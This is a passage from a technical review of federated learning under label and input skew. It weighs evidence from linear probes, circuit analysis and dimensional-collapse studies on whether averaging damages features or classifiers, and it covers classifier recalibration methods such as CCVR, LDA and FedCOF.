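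**Private layers.** Layers that clients keep out of the averaging don't change when the new global model arrives. The researchers tried private classifiers, private batch normalization, and a growing number of private layers counted from the input. Keeping more of the extractor private generally gave tighter class clusters on local images and smaller changes after averaging. The smaller changes are partly built into the test, since a fully private model wouldn't change at all. *PLayer-FL* recommends nearly the reverse, averaging the early layers and keeping later ones local, because early layers learn features that transfer between clients. The recommendations differ largely because tight clusters on a client's own images and useful sharing between clients are different goals.

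Starting from weights pre-trained on a large image collection shrank the changes in class spread and in the fit to the next layer, and greatly reduced the accuracy drop. The early layers already produce useful features, so local training probably changes them less, which would pass less damage on to later layers.

### Better features for other clients

Averaging also helped features work across styles. Zhu and colleagues froze the ResNet models from round 50 of training on DomainNet and trained linear probes on their features, using images from each style in turn. Before averaging, a client's features worked well for its own style but worse for other clients' styles, while the averaged model's features worked well across styles. The averaged model can therefore do worse on a client's current images and still have learned features that are more useful across clients.

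This suggests that the accuracy drop may not reflect only damage to the features. A client trained only on sketches may learn features that depend on outlines, which help with sketches but not with photographs. Averaging weakens those specialized features and adds features learned by other clients. The probes don't test whether the averaged model's own classifier uses these features well.

To test the classifier's role, Zhu and colleagues kept the averaged extractor fixed and trained only the classifier on each client's images for ten epochs. This improved both the fit between features and classifier and the test accuracy at every stage of training they examined, so some of the lost accuracy could be recovered without changing the features. However, the retrained classifier also adapts to the client's own style, so repairing an averaging error may not account for all of the gain.

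Changing only the classifier also leaves the shared features intact. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) finds that fine-tuning the final global model on one client's data destabilizes the features it learned from all clients. On seven datasets, training the classifier first and then the whole network gave a better balance between local accuracy and generalization. This fits the earlier result from Ren and colleagues that features move less when the classifier has been trained first.

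## Whether averaging destroys class information or makes it unreadable

An averaged model that gets half its test images wrong may have features that no longer distinguish the classes, or it may have good features and a classifier that doesn't fit them. Retraining the last layer can fix only the second problem. Experiments on small image classifiers suggest that the classifier causes most of the accuracy loss under label skew, although some of the tests behind this conclusion are weaker than they look.

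### What each hypothesis predicts

Suppose an averaged extractor maps every cat to (1, 0) and every dog to (0, 1), and the averaged classifier uses the first feature as the cat score and the second feature plus 2 as the dog score. The model labels every image a dog, but a new classifier on the same features could classify every image correctly, so the class information is unreadable rather than lost. In the earlier example of two clients with swapped hidden units, the information is lost, and no new classifier could help.

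If averaging destroys class information, a new classifier trained on the frozen features should do about as badly as the old one. If it only makes the information unreadable, the new classifier should do nearly as well as one trained on the features of a model that had evenly distributed data. Real models can suffer from both problems, and linear probes give a way to divide the damage. Let $A$ be the averaged model's accuracy and $P$ the accuracy of a linear probe on its features, and let $A_0$ and $P_0$ be the same quantities for a model trained on even data. Then

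$$A_0-A=(P_0-P)+\big[(P-A)-(P_0-A_0)\big]$$

The term $P_0-P$ measures the damage to the features that a linear classifier can detect. The term in square brackets measures how much worse the model's own classifier fits its features. The looser class clusters that Zhu and colleagues found after averaging don't show whether class information was destroyed, because clusters can spread out without overlapping.

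### Probing the averaged model

Haseeb, Masood and Sohail (2025) argued in *Mechanistic Analysis of Circuit Preservation in Federated Learning* that conflicting client updates overwrite the parts of the network that recognize each class. In 2026 they revised the paper as *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg*, with harder datasets and more tests. They now argue instead that most class information survives but the classifier can't use it.

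The revised experiments use ten clients, 100 rounds and five local passes per round. They test a small convolutional network (CNN) and a ResNet on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. These networks are sparse: training forces most of their weights to zero. This makes it easier to trace which parts of the network contribute to a prediction. A control experiment repeats the CIFAR-10 CNN with ordinary dense weights.

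The researchers froze each global model's extractor and tried two replacements for its classifier. One was a linear probe trained for 50 epochs on the full training set. The other was the model's own classifier, trained for five more epochs on 200 images balanced across the classes. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with even data before the arrow and $\alpha=0.05$ after it.

| Model | Own classifier | Linear probe | Retrained on 200 images |
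|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 68.3 → 43.1 | 68.5 → 64.7 | 65.9 → 53.3 |
| CIFAR-10, dense CNN | 74.2 → 49.9 | 74.2 → 65.8 | 62.7 → 60.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 59.7 → 34.2 | 54.0 → 49.4 | 59.4 → 42.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, CNN | 90.9 → 76.7 | 91.2 → 89.8 | 90.1 → 86.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet | 89.7 → 72.4 | 86.5 → 83.4 | 89.6 → 82.2 |

For the sparse CNN on CIFAR-10, label skew lowered accuracy by 25.2 points but probe accuracy by only 3.8. By the formula above, about 15 percent of the drop comes from the features and the rest from the classifier. In the other sparse networks, the features' share is between 10 and 18 percent. In the dense network, the features account for 8.4 of 24.3 points, or 35 percent. Ordinary federated models are dense, so the 35 percent figure is probably more relevant, although it comes from one network and one dataset.

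When the skew was milder, averaging destroyed less class information and made less of it unreadable. At $\alpha=0.2$, the sparse CNN's own accuracy was 55.5 percent and its probe accuracy was 66.9 percent. At $\alpha=0.5$, they were 63.8 and 67.5 percent.

The ResNet probes did worse than the models' own classifiers on even data. Those classifiers are also linear, so a well-trained probe should at least nearly match them. The ResNet probes therefore seem not to have reached their best accuracy, and the table probably somewhat understates the quality of the skewed ResNets' features.

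### What the extra labelled images contribute

The probe learns from all 50,000 labelled training images in CIFAR-10. This gives it little advantage when the data are even, because every client's classifier has also trained on all the classes in equal proportions. When the data are skewed, only the probe has trained this way, so its 21.7-point lead over the sparse CNN's own classifier reflects both the class information in the features and a large training set from which to learn where each class lies.

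Retraining on 200 images, a rough test of how much the size of the training set matters, recovered 10.2 points, less than half of the probe's gain. In the dense network it recovered 10.8 of 15.9 points. A small balanced sample can therefore recover a fair share of the gain, and recovery from so few images is harder to credit to the sample itself.

There is also no probe on an untrained network, so it isn't clear how much of the 64.7 percent reflects anything the clients learned. The CNN produces 4,096 features per image, and a linear classifier with that many features can do reasonably well even if the extractor has learned little, as Alain and Bengio found on digits. But wherever the information came from, a linear classifier reaches 64.7 percent on the averaged model's features, while the model's own classifier reaches 43.1 percent.

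### The remaining gap of 15 points

After retraining on 200 images, the skewed sparse CNN was still 15 points below the model trained on even data (53.3 against 68.3 percent). Haseeb and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the features have degraded too. The features probably have degraded, but that explains much less than 15 points, because the probe reached 64.7 percent on the same features. At least 11.4 of the 15 points are therefore due to a suboptimal classifier.

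It isn't surprising that 200 images weren't enough, since the classifier has 40,970 parameters and five passes over so few images give few gradient steps. The procedure made even the evenly trained models slightly worse in most cases, and much worse in the dense network, where accuracy fell from 74.2 to 62.7 percent. The skewed dense model ended up only 2.0 points behind that control.

The dense results give an estimated feature damage of 2.0 points with 200 training images and 8.4 with the full training set. The second estimate is more trustworthy because, with little training data, both classifiers are limited mainly by the data, which hides differences between the features. Training probes on, for example, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 images would show where the difference emerges.

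### Circuits tuned to a single class

Haseeb and colleagues also looked for the parts of each network that recognize a given class. They froze the weights and gave every channel (one filter's output in a convolutional layer) a switch, then searched for the smallest set of channels the network needed to still classify images of that class correctly. They call this set the class's circuit. The approach comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts.

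With even data, different clients' circuits for the same class overlapped by about 0.80, measured as the number of channels the circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. With $\alpha=0.05$ the overlap fell to about 0.45. For two circuits of equal size, this means sharing 62 percent of their channels instead of 89 percent. The overlap also fell in the dense networks, from about 0.70 to 0.38, while each client's own circuits stayed stable from round to round, with an overlap of about 0.90. Clients with different data therefore come to rely on different channels. This fits the other evidence of feature shift, but it doesn't show whether the averaged model has lost anything.

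The researchers extracted circuits from the averaged model. Even classes on which the model scored 0 percent had circuits that scored close to 100 percent. The full CIFAR-10 ResNet, for example, recognized no cats, but a circuit of 88 channels within it classified 97.5 percent of cat images correctly. Switching off a class's circuit usually reduced accuracy on that class to nearly zero.

These scores count only images of the circuit's own class, so a circuit that labels every image "cat" would get 100 percent. For example, suppose a model has two channels that both equal 1 for every image, and so contain no class information. Its classifier uses channel 1 as the score for cats and channel 2 as the score for dogs. With only channel 1 switched on, the model labels every image a cat and gets every cat right. With only channel 1 switched off, it labels every image a dog and gets every cat wrong,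 so channel 1 passes both tests.

For classes the full model never recognizes, switching off the circuit is even less informative, because accuracy is already zero. A better test would run the cat circuit on images of the other nine classes and count how often it predicts "cat". Until someone does this, the circuit scores are weak evidence that class information survives.

The same weakness may explain an odd result in the original paper, where five clients trained on MNIST digits and the researchers applied each client's circuits to the averaged model's weights. When each client had three classes of its own, a circuit's accuracy on its class jumped between nearly 100 percent and 0 from one round to the next. Haseeb and colleagues interpreted this as clients taking turns overwriting one another. But a circuit that detected a digit would probably lose accuracy more gradually, whereas one that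 gives the same answer to nearly every image would switch abruptly when that answer changed.

When all clients also shared the digit 0, its circuits stayed at or near 100 percent while those of the unshared digits kept collapsing. Updates that agree may preserve a circuit, but a simpler explanation is that every client raises the scores for 0, which biases the averaged model towards that answer.

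### Reading one model's features with another model's classifier

To test for coordinate mismatch, Haseeb and colleagues fed the skewed model's features into the classifier of the model trained on even data. For the CIFAR-10 CNN, this gave 12.7 percent accuracy, barely above chance. They then used SVCCA to find matching directions in the two feature spaces and linearly mapped the skewed model's features into the other model's coordinates, which raised the same classifier's accuracy to 66.3 percent. For the ResNet, accuracy rose from 11.6 to 50.3 percent.

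The low scores without a mapping are weak evidence about federated learning, because ordinary networks can also score badly without one. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) connected the early layers of one image classifier to the late layers of another that differed only in its random starting weights. Without a mapping, the combined network's cross-entropy with the second network's predictions averaged 6.99 over the layers of a ten-layer CNN trained on CIFAR-10, which is worse than the 2.30 from giving all ten classes equal probability. A linear mapping trained at the connection restored most of the accuracy, and nearly all of it in a ResNet. Two evenly trained federated models from different seeds would probably need a mapping as well, but the mechanistic study doesn't include that comparison.

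A mismatch between two models' coordinates also doesn't explain why one of them performs badly, since a model loses no accuracy as long as its own classifier fits its features. Only the probe and the retraining experiment test whether the skewed model's classifier fits its features.

The high score after mapping is more informative, provided the mapping was fitted on separate data. Haseeb and colleagues don't say which images they used to fit it. If they used the 10,000 test images, the CNN's score could be inflated, because a linear fit with 4,096 features would explain about 41 percent of the variance even in unrelated targets. The ResNet has only 256 features, which would explain under 3 percent, so overfitting is less likely to account for its recovery to 50.3 percent.

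A linear mapping followed by a linear classifier is itself a linear classifier, so it can't extract more class information than the best linear probe. The mapped features still scored slightly higher than the study's probes (66.3 against 64.7 percent for the CNN, and 50.3 against 49.4 for the ResNet). For the CNN, this could be because the mapping was fitted on the test images or because the probes hadn't finished training. In either case, the mapping largely repeats the probe experiment.

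The study's last test uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each feature vector as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary. The researchers trained one dictionary of 2,048 entries on the features that both CIFAR-10 CNNs produced for the same images, with a separate encoder and decoder for each model. Both models used 2,021 of the entries. The training itself produces part of this overlap, because it rewards a shared code that can rebuild both models' features.

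The dictionary can also convert the skewed model's features into the even model's. The even model's classifier scored 59.0 percent on the converted features, close to the 64.2 percent it scored on its own features after they passed through the same dictionary. The corresponding scores with the dense networks were 67.6 and 70.2 percent. Much of the information the even model's classifier needs can therefore be recovered from the skewed model's features.

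Translation the other way gave 36.5 percent, below the 40.5 percent that the skewed classifier scored on its own rebuilt features. A perfect translation would reproduce the skewed model's own features, so a much higher score was never likely. The test therefore can't show how that classifier would handle better features, though Haseeb and colleagues take the result as evidence that it performs poorly whatever features it gets.

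A successful mapping also doesn't prove that two models rely on the same information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained a network on patches of plain colour and used a trained linear connection to join it to a digit classifier trained only on grey digits. The combined model sorted the colours with 100 percent accuracy, although the images contained no digits. Even random vectors, clustered into ten groups, worked as input. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes such results to the method's failure to account for which input changes each model ignores. These results weaken the claim that the skewed and even models share the same features. They do less to weaken the claim that class information survives, because colour reliably indicated the class in that experiment.

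### A second test, on clients' own data

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Tackling Feature-Classifier Mismatch in Federated Learning via Prompt-Driven Feature Transformation*. They trained a model with FedAvg on CIFAR-10 at $\alpha=0.5$, and its accuracy on clients' test data was 60.1 percent. Inserting a linear layer between the extractor and the classifier and training it on each client's data raised accuracy to 70.7 percent. Retraining the classifier instead raised it to 71.4 percent. Wu and colleagues conclude that the extractor and the classifier are both strong but don't fit together.

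The experiment supports this for the extractor but not for the classifier. Almost any classifier, even one with random weights, can produce any linear scores when a freely trained linear layer is placed in front of it. The two repairs are therefore nearly the same test, which is why their results are so close.

Both repairs also adapt to each client's class proportions. If 80 percent of a client's images show dogs, a classifier that always predicts "dog" is 80 percent accurate on that client's data without using the features. In the mechanistic study, which tested on balanced data, a probe gained only 3.7 points at the same value of $\alpha$. The networks and splits differ, but local class proportions probably account for a good part of the 11-point gain.

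Wu and colleagues also argue that the mismatch harms the features during training, because clients keep changing the extractor to suit a poorly fitting classifier. Their method, FedPFT, adjusts the features to the classifier at the start of each local training phase. It raised the accuracy of retrained classifiers by only 0.6 points at $\alpha=0.5$ and 1.5 points at $\alpha=1$. Adding contrastive learning, a separate objective for training the features, brought that accuracy to 76.8 percent at $\alpha=0.5$. FedAvg's features can therefore be improved, but removing the mismatch seems to contribute little to the improvement.

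### Dimensional collapse

The best-known evidence for damaged features is dimensional collapse, in which the features vary along fewer directions. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Dimensional Collapse in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, trained a MobileNetV2 network on CIFAR-100 with ten clients and four levels of label skew. They passed the test images through each global model and computed the singular values of the features' covariance matrix, which measure the variance along each principal direction. When labels were spread evenly across clients, nearly all of the 100 largest values were above a fixed threshold. The number above it fell steadily as the skew increased. The clients' local models showed the same pattern.

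Shi and colleagues explain this with a network of linear layers. Let $\sigma_k$ be the $k$-th singular value of the whole extractor, which measures how strongly it passes on one direction of the input. During local training, $\sigma_k$ grows at a rate proportional to $u_k^\top G\,v_k$, where $v_k$ is that input direction, $u_k$ is a matching direction in the space of class scores, and

$$G=\sum_c \mu_c\,(e_c-\bar\gamma_c)\,\bar X_c^\top$$

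Here $\mu_c$ is the share of class $c$ in the client's data, $\bar X_c$ is that class's mean input, and $e_c-\bar\gamma_c$ is the gap between the correct label and the mean predicted probabilities. Each class contributes a matrix of rank one, so a client with images of three classes has a $G$ of rank at most three. With all 100 classes, the rank can reach 99. A client with few classes therefore strengthens few directions. *Sharpness-aware Federated Graph Learning* (2025) extends the argument to networks that process graphs.

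This explains why most directions don't grow, but not why directions that the global model already has would disappear. Collapse in the clients' models also doesn't automatically carry over to their average. If one client's extractor keeps only the first two of four inputs and another's keeps only the last two, their average keeps all four at half strength. Shi and colleagues observed collapse in both local and global models, but they only inferred from the similar curves that the global model inherits it.

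Fewer directions also don't necessarily mean less class information. A linear classifier can tell apart a hundred classes that lie at different points on a circle, which has only two dimensions to work with, though slight noise would cause errors. A direction with little variance may also carry information that a classifier could amplify. Csiszárik and colleagues found that the size of a principal component doesn't directly indicate how much useful information it contains. The fixed threshold is another complication, because halving the length of all features divides every singular value by four without changing the information in the features.

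The case that collapse does real harm rests mainly on attempts to prevent it. Shi and colleagues' method, FedDecorr, penalizes correlations between features during local training. If $K$ is the correlation matrix of the $d$ features, with singular values $\lambda_i$ and mean $\bar\lambda$, then

$$\sum_i(\lambda_i-\bar\lambda)^2=\lVert K\rVert_F^2-d$$

Reducing the squared entries of $K$ therefore evens out the variance across directions, and it takes much less computation than finding the singular values at every step. At $\alpha=0.05$, the penalty raised FedAvg's accuracy from 59.9 to 61.5 percent on CIFAR-100 and from 35.0 to 40.3 percent on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. With 100 clients instead of ten, the penalty raised TinyImageNet accuracy from 21.5 to 30.6 percent.

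These gains can't all come from repairing the effects of label skew, since FedDecorr also added about two points on TinyImageNet when the labels were spread evenly across clients. The larger gain with 200 classes suggests how the collapse results might fit with the probe results. Ten classes need only nine directions to be fully symmetric and well separated, so a CIFAR-10 model can lose many directions before its classes start to overlap. A model with 100 or 200 classes has fewer directions to spare. The mechanistic study covers only ten-class datasets, and its finding that little information is lost may not hold for datasets with more classes. Training probes on Shi and colleagues' models, with and without FedDecorr, would test this.

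The similar term "rank collapse" means something else in work on language models. *Preventing Rank Collapse in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation with Client Heterogeneity* (2026) studies clients that train LoRA corrections of different ranks. Over the rounds, the global correction becomes concentrated in the ranks that all clients share. This collapse is in the parameter update, and the model's features may still vary in many directions.

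### Forgetting classes that a client lacks

Clients lose the ability to recognize absent classes during local training, before their models are averaged. *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022) reports per-class accuracy for five clients before and after local training, following 400 rounds. Local training raised accuracy on a client's common classes above the global model's, but left accuracy on its rare classes far below it and accuracy on its absent classes almost zero. *Towards Fast and Stable Federated Learning* (2023) likewise found that accuracy on a class fell almost as much when a client had a few images of it as when it had none.

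A model can have zero accuracy on a class even when its features still distinguish that class. A client without cats only ever pushes the weight vector for cats away from the features of its own examples, so the score for cats can fall below all the others while cats still have distinctive features. *Rethinking Client Drift in Federated Learning* (2023) offers some evidence that the features get worse too. It plots a local model's features after ordinary training on skewed data, and some classes overlap that stay separate in a model trained with the paper's own method. This comparison is visual, so it doesn't show how much class information a new classifier could recover.

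Most later work tries to prevent forgetting without examining which part of the model forgets. *Exploring Vacant Classes in Label-Skewed Federated Learning* (2024) presents FedVLS, which uses distillation to preserve a client model's knowledge of classes missing from the client's data. Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs. FedVLS improved accuracy at $\alpha=0.05$, where some competing methods got worse late in training. Imitating outputs constrains the extractor and the classifier together, so the improvement is compatible with either hypothesis.

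*FedCC* (2026) deals with missing classes in a system where the server averages the clients' predicted probabilities on shared, unlabelled images and never averages their parameters. The problem still arises there, which confirms that parameter averaging isn't needed to cause it.

Averaging may even restore some of what local training removes, as the probes of Zhu and colleagues suggested for input shift. These studies have no comparable result for label skew, because Haseeb and colleagues compare two finished global models, one trained on even data and one on uneven data. Their skewed models score 3.8 or 8.4 points lower in probe accuracy, and that loss could have occurred during local training, averaging, or both. Probing the clients' models on all ten classes just before an averaging step, and the global model just after it, would show where the loss occurs.

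## Recalibrating the classifier after training

If the averaged model's classifier fits its features badly, the server can keep the features fixed and refit the classifier after training. Haseeb and colleagues did this with 200 labelled images, but a server in a real federation has no images. In 2021, Luo and colleagues proposed classifier calibration with virtual representations (CCVR), which trains the classifier on artificial features instead. They had first tried to constrain the classifier during training, by normalizing its weight vectors or penalizing their distance from the global ones, but neither method changed accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than about a percentage point.

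### How CCVR works

1. The server sends the final global extractor to all clients.
2. Each client passes its training images through this extractor and computes the mean and covariance of the features for each class it holds.
3. The client sends these statistics to the server, along with its number of images per class.
4. The server pools the statistics into one mean and one covariance per class.
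5. For each class, the server draws artificial features from the Gaussian distribution with that mean and covariance. Luo and colleagues drew between 100 and 2,000 per class.
6. The server retrains the classifier on the artificial features, starting from the averaged weights. The extractor stays fixed.

For the pooling step, take one class and let client $k$ have $N_k$ images of it, with feature mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$. With $N$ images in total, the pooled statistics are

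$$\mu=\sum_k\frac{N_k}{N}\,\mu_k$$

$$\Sigma=\sum_k\frac{N_k-1}{N-1}\,\Sigma_k+\sum_k\frac{N_k}{N-1}\,\mu_k\mu_k^\top-\frac{N}{N-1}\,\mu\mu^\top$$

Suppose there is only one feature. One client has three images with features −1, 0 and 1, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. Another has two images with features 4 and 6, so its mean is 5 and its variance is 2. The pooled mean is $(3\cdot0+2\cdot5)/5=2$, and the pooled variance is

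$$\frac{2\cdot1+1\cdot2}{4}+\frac{3\cdot0+2\cdot25}{4}-\frac{5\cdot4}{4}=1+12.5-5=8.5$$

This is exactly the variance of the five numbers −1, 0, 1, 4 and 6. Averaging the two clients' variances would give only 1.5, because it ignores the gap between their means.

### Why feature shift doesn't distort the statistics

All clients compute their statistics with the same extractor, so an image would get the same features at any client. The means and covariances therefore share one coordinate system, and the server can combine them.

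Pooling could fail if clients used locally trained extractors. Suppose client A's extractor gives cats the mean (3, 0) and dogs the mean (0, 3), while client B's extractor swaps the two features. With equally many images at each client, the pooled mean is (1.5, 1.5) for both classes. If the spread within each class is the same in all directions, the pooled covariances are identical too. No classifier could separate cats from dogs using these statistics, although each client's features separate them perfectly.

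CCVR avoids feature shift only during calibration. Client models still drift apart in every training round, and calibration does not undo any effect this has on the averaged extractor.

### How much accuracy calibration recovers

Luo and colleagues tested CCVR with ten clients and 100 rounds of FedAvg. To see how much a better classifier could help, they also retrained the classifier on the real features of the whole training set, which a real federation couldn't do. CINIC-10 is a ten-class dataset of images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

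| Dataset | FedAvg | After CCVR | Retrained on all real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\alpha=0.5$ | 68.6 | 71.0 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-10, $\alpha=0.1$ | 58.6 | 62.7 | 64.7 |
| CIFAR-10, $\alpha=0.05$ | 52.3 | 55.0 | 57.5 |
| CINIC-10, $\alpha=0.5$ | 60.2 | 70.0 | 73.5 |
| CIFAR-100, $\alpha=0.5$ | 66.3 | 66.6 | 66.8 |

CCVR achieves between half and three quarters of the gain from real data. On CIFAR-100, even real data adds only 0.6 points. Luo and colleagues attribute this to poorly separated features. Another possible reason is that they retrained CCVR's classifier for this dataset with a learning rate of 0.00001, a hundredth of the rate they used on the other datasets.

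A benchmark supports their explanation. In *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?*, Lin, Qi and colleagues (2026) applied CCVR and five later methods that build classifiers from feature statistics to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with $\alpha=0.3$. On FedAvg's extractor, the six classifiers scored between 33.1 and 35.5 percent, while FedAvg's own classifier scored 34.8 percent. Most of the six don't use gradient descent, so a low learning rate can't explain this result. On an extractor trained with FedYoYo, a method that uses self-distillation, the same six methods raised accuracy from 34.6 percent to between 48.5 and 51.6 percent. The two models had almost the same accuracy before calibration but very different features.

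### The accuracy loss that remains

Calibration improves each CIFAR-10 model but hardly reduces the accuracy lost to label skew. When $\alpha$ falls from 0.5 to 0.05, FedAvg's accuracy drops by 16.3 points. With classifiers retrained on all the real data, it still drops by 15.0 points. If the retrained classifiers are close to the best possible, about 92 percent of the drop comes from the features.

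This conflicts with Haseeb and colleagues' probe results. Over the same range of $\alpha$, their sparse CNN lost 20.7 points with its own classifier but only 2.8 with a linear probe, so the features accounted for about 14 percent of the loss.

Differences between the networks may explain much of the disagreement. Haseeb and colleagues' CNN gives the classifier 4,096 features. The network used by Luo and colleagues passes each image through layers of only 84 units before producing 256 features, so the classifier can't use any information that those layers discard. The retraining may also have stopped too early, which would hurt the most skewed models most because they start with the worst classifiers. Training probes to convergence on both networks would help distinguish these explanations. Until then, the conclusion that label skew mainly damages the classifier may hold only for networks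 with many features.

### MOON before and after calibration

Luo and colleagues also calibrated models trained with MOON, which pulls local features toward the global model's. The table shows MOON's accuracy minus FedAvg's, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Before calibration | After CCVR | Retrained on all real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\alpha=0.5$ | +1.9 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, $\alpha=0.1$ | −1.2 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
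| CIFAR-10, $\alpha=0.05$ | −2.4 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| CINIC-10, $\alpha=0.5$ | +5.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| CIFAR-100, $\alpha=0.5$ | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.7 |

At $\alpha=0.1$ and $0.05$, MOON trails FedAvg before calibration and leads it after retraining on real data. Luo and colleagues conclude that MOON learns good features but a poor classifier, and suggest there may be a trade-off between the two.

The evidence that MOON's classifier is worse is fairly strong, because its deficit disappears when both methods get a new classifier. Its features may also be better, but the evidence for that is weak, because MOON's leads of 0.2 and 0.6 points are smaller than FedAvg's standard deviation between runs, which is about one point. The opposite happens on CIFAR-10 at $\alpha=0.5$ and on CINIC-10, where MOON leads at first but loses its lead after calibration.

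Except on CIFAR-100, most of the accuracy difference between MOON and FedAvg seems to come from their classifiers, even though MOON's penalty acts on the features. Comparisons of methods meant to improve features should therefore report accuracy before and after refitting the classifier.

### The cost of assuming Gaussian features

The pooled mean and covariance are exact for the training images, so the gap between CCVR and retraining on real data must come from later steps. Drawing more artificial features doesn't close the gap. At $\alpha=0.1$ on CIFAR-10, 50 per class gave 61.1 percent accuracy, 1,000 gave 62.6 and 2,000 gave 62.7, still two points below the result with real data. Retraining on 100 real images per class gave 63.6 percent, more than CCVR reached with statistics from fifty times as many images. The most likely reason is that real features don't follow a Gaussian distribution.

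*Distribution Alignment for One-Shot Federated Learning via Optimal Transport* (2026) likewise treats the Gaussian only as a summary of the features' location and spread, because deep features generally aren't Gaussian. Input shift could make the approximation worse. In the one-feature example, the two clients' images form separate groups around 0 and 5, but the pooled Gaussian is centred at 2, where there are no images. The server would train the classifier on many artificial features unlike those of any real image.

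Luo and colleagues doubted that the assumption would hold for language tasks or Transformers. In *The Gaussian-Head OFL Family* (2026), Turazza, Picone and Mamei tested it with DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model. A Gaussian classifier reached 84.8 percent accuracy on CLINC150, where the task is to recognize which of 151 intents a user's request expresses. On SST-2, a sentiment task, the best Gaussian classifier scored 82.7 percent, but a linear classifier trained on features sampled from the Gaussians scored only 70.5 percent. The statistics can therefore be useful even when training on sampled features works poorly.

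### Classifiers computed directly from the statistics

Several later methods skip the sampling and retraining. If each class is Gaussian and all classes share a covariance $\Sigma$, Bayes' rule gives the best classifier directly. Its weight vector and constant for class $c$ are

$$\varphi_c=\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c,\qquad b_c=\log\pi_c-\tfrac12\,\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

where $\pi_c$ is the class's share of the images. This is linear discriminant analysis (LDA). The inverse covariance gives less weight to directions in which features vary a lot within a class.

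*Capture Global Feature Statistics for One-Shot Federated Learning* (Guan, Zhou and Gu, 2025) uses this form of classifier with a fixed extractor pre-trained on ImageNet. Each client sends its class counts, the sum of its feature vectors in each class, and one matrix $\sum_x f(x)f(x)^\top$ summed over all its images. The server adds these up across clients, so the result doesn't depend on how the images are divided. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 63.95 percent at every tested value of $\alpha$, with either 10 or 50 clients. The result of CCVR after FedAvg does depend on the division, because label skew has already affected its extractor.

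Turazza and colleagues report 86.1 percent on CIFAR-10 for a similar LDA classifier and compare it with the 63.95 percent published for Guan and colleagues' method. But when they ran that method themselves, with the same type of pre-trained ResNet-18, it scored 76.6 percent. More than half of the 22-point difference therefore seems to come from the experimental setup.

Part of the remaining difference may come from how the covariance is computed. Guan and colleagues measure spread around the mean of all features, so their covariance includes the differences between classes, while Turazza and colleagues measure it around each class's own mean. For a related classifier, Goswami, Magistri and colleagues (2024), in *Covariances for Free*, found that leaving out the between-class part raised accuracy by 0.2 points on CIFAR-100 and by 3.4 points on Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models.

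Even with a good covariance estimate, these methods depend on what the fixed extractor can distinguish. Turazza and colleagues compared their LDA classifier with 50 rounds of FedAvg:

| Dataset | LDA, any $\alpha$ | FedAvg, $\alpha=0.05$ | FedAvg, $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.1 | 77.4 | 91.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.9 | 62.5 | 68.6 |
| SVHN | 62.2 | 78.8 | 92.1 |

On the two CIFAR datasets, LDA is more accurate than FedAvg under severe skew but less accurate under milder skew. On SVHN's house numbers, FedAvg is much more accurate in both cases, probably because features learned from ImageNet photographs don't separate digits well. Freezing the extractor avoids feature shift, but it isn't worthwhile if the extractor doesn't suit the task.

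### Estimating covariances from the means alone

A covariance matrix for 768 features has 589,824 entries, and CCVR sends one for each class at each client. Goswami and colleagues avoid sending any. Their method, FedCOF, uses the fact that the mean of $n$ randomly drawn feature vectors has covariance $\Sigma/n$. The scatter of the clients' means therefore reveals the spread of the individual features. Let $K$ clients hold the class, and let $\delta_k=\mu_k-\mu$ be the gap between client $k$'s mean and the pooled mean. The estimate is

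$$\hat\Sigma=\frac{\sum_k N_k\,\delta_k\delta_k^\top}{K-1}$$

In an experiment on CIFAR-100 with 100 clients and a pre-trained vision transformer, FedCOF reached 73.2 percent accuracy, compared with 73.8 percent for the same classifier with the real covariances. The clients sent 8.9 megabytes in total with FedCOF, compared with 6,780 megabytes with the real covariances.

The estimate is correct on average only if all clients' images of a class come from the same distribution. In the one-feature example, it gives $3\cdot(0-2)^2+2\cdot(5-2)^2=30$, far above the true pooled variance of 8.5, because it treats the whole gap between the clients' means as random variation.

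Goswami and colleagues tested this weakness on DomainNet with six clients, each holding images in a different style. FedCOF scored 74.1 percent, while Fed3R, a ridge-regression method that uses exact second-order statistics, scored 81.9 percent. FedCOF's accuracy rose to 78.8 percent when each client split its images into random groups and sent ten means per class. This gives the server more means, and differences between groups at the same client really are due to chance.

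The same study also tested CCVR's final step, sampling features and retraining the classifier on them, against computing a classifier directly from the same kind of statistics. On Stanford Cars with a pre-trained MobileNetV2, CCVR reached 36.0 percent and the direct method 47.2. On CIFAR-100 with another network, CCVR was ahead, 57.5 to 56.4. Sampling and retraining can therefore waste much of the information the clients send, though it is not always worse.

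### Adapting and updating the statistics

Lin and colleagues use pooled statistics to give each client its own classifier. Their method, FedGRC, moves the shared class mean $\mu_c$ part of the way toward client $k$'s mean $\mu_{c,k}$:

$$\tilde\mu_{c,k}=\mu_c+\frac{n_{c,k}}{n_{c,k}+m_0}\,(\mu_{c,k}-\mu_c)$$

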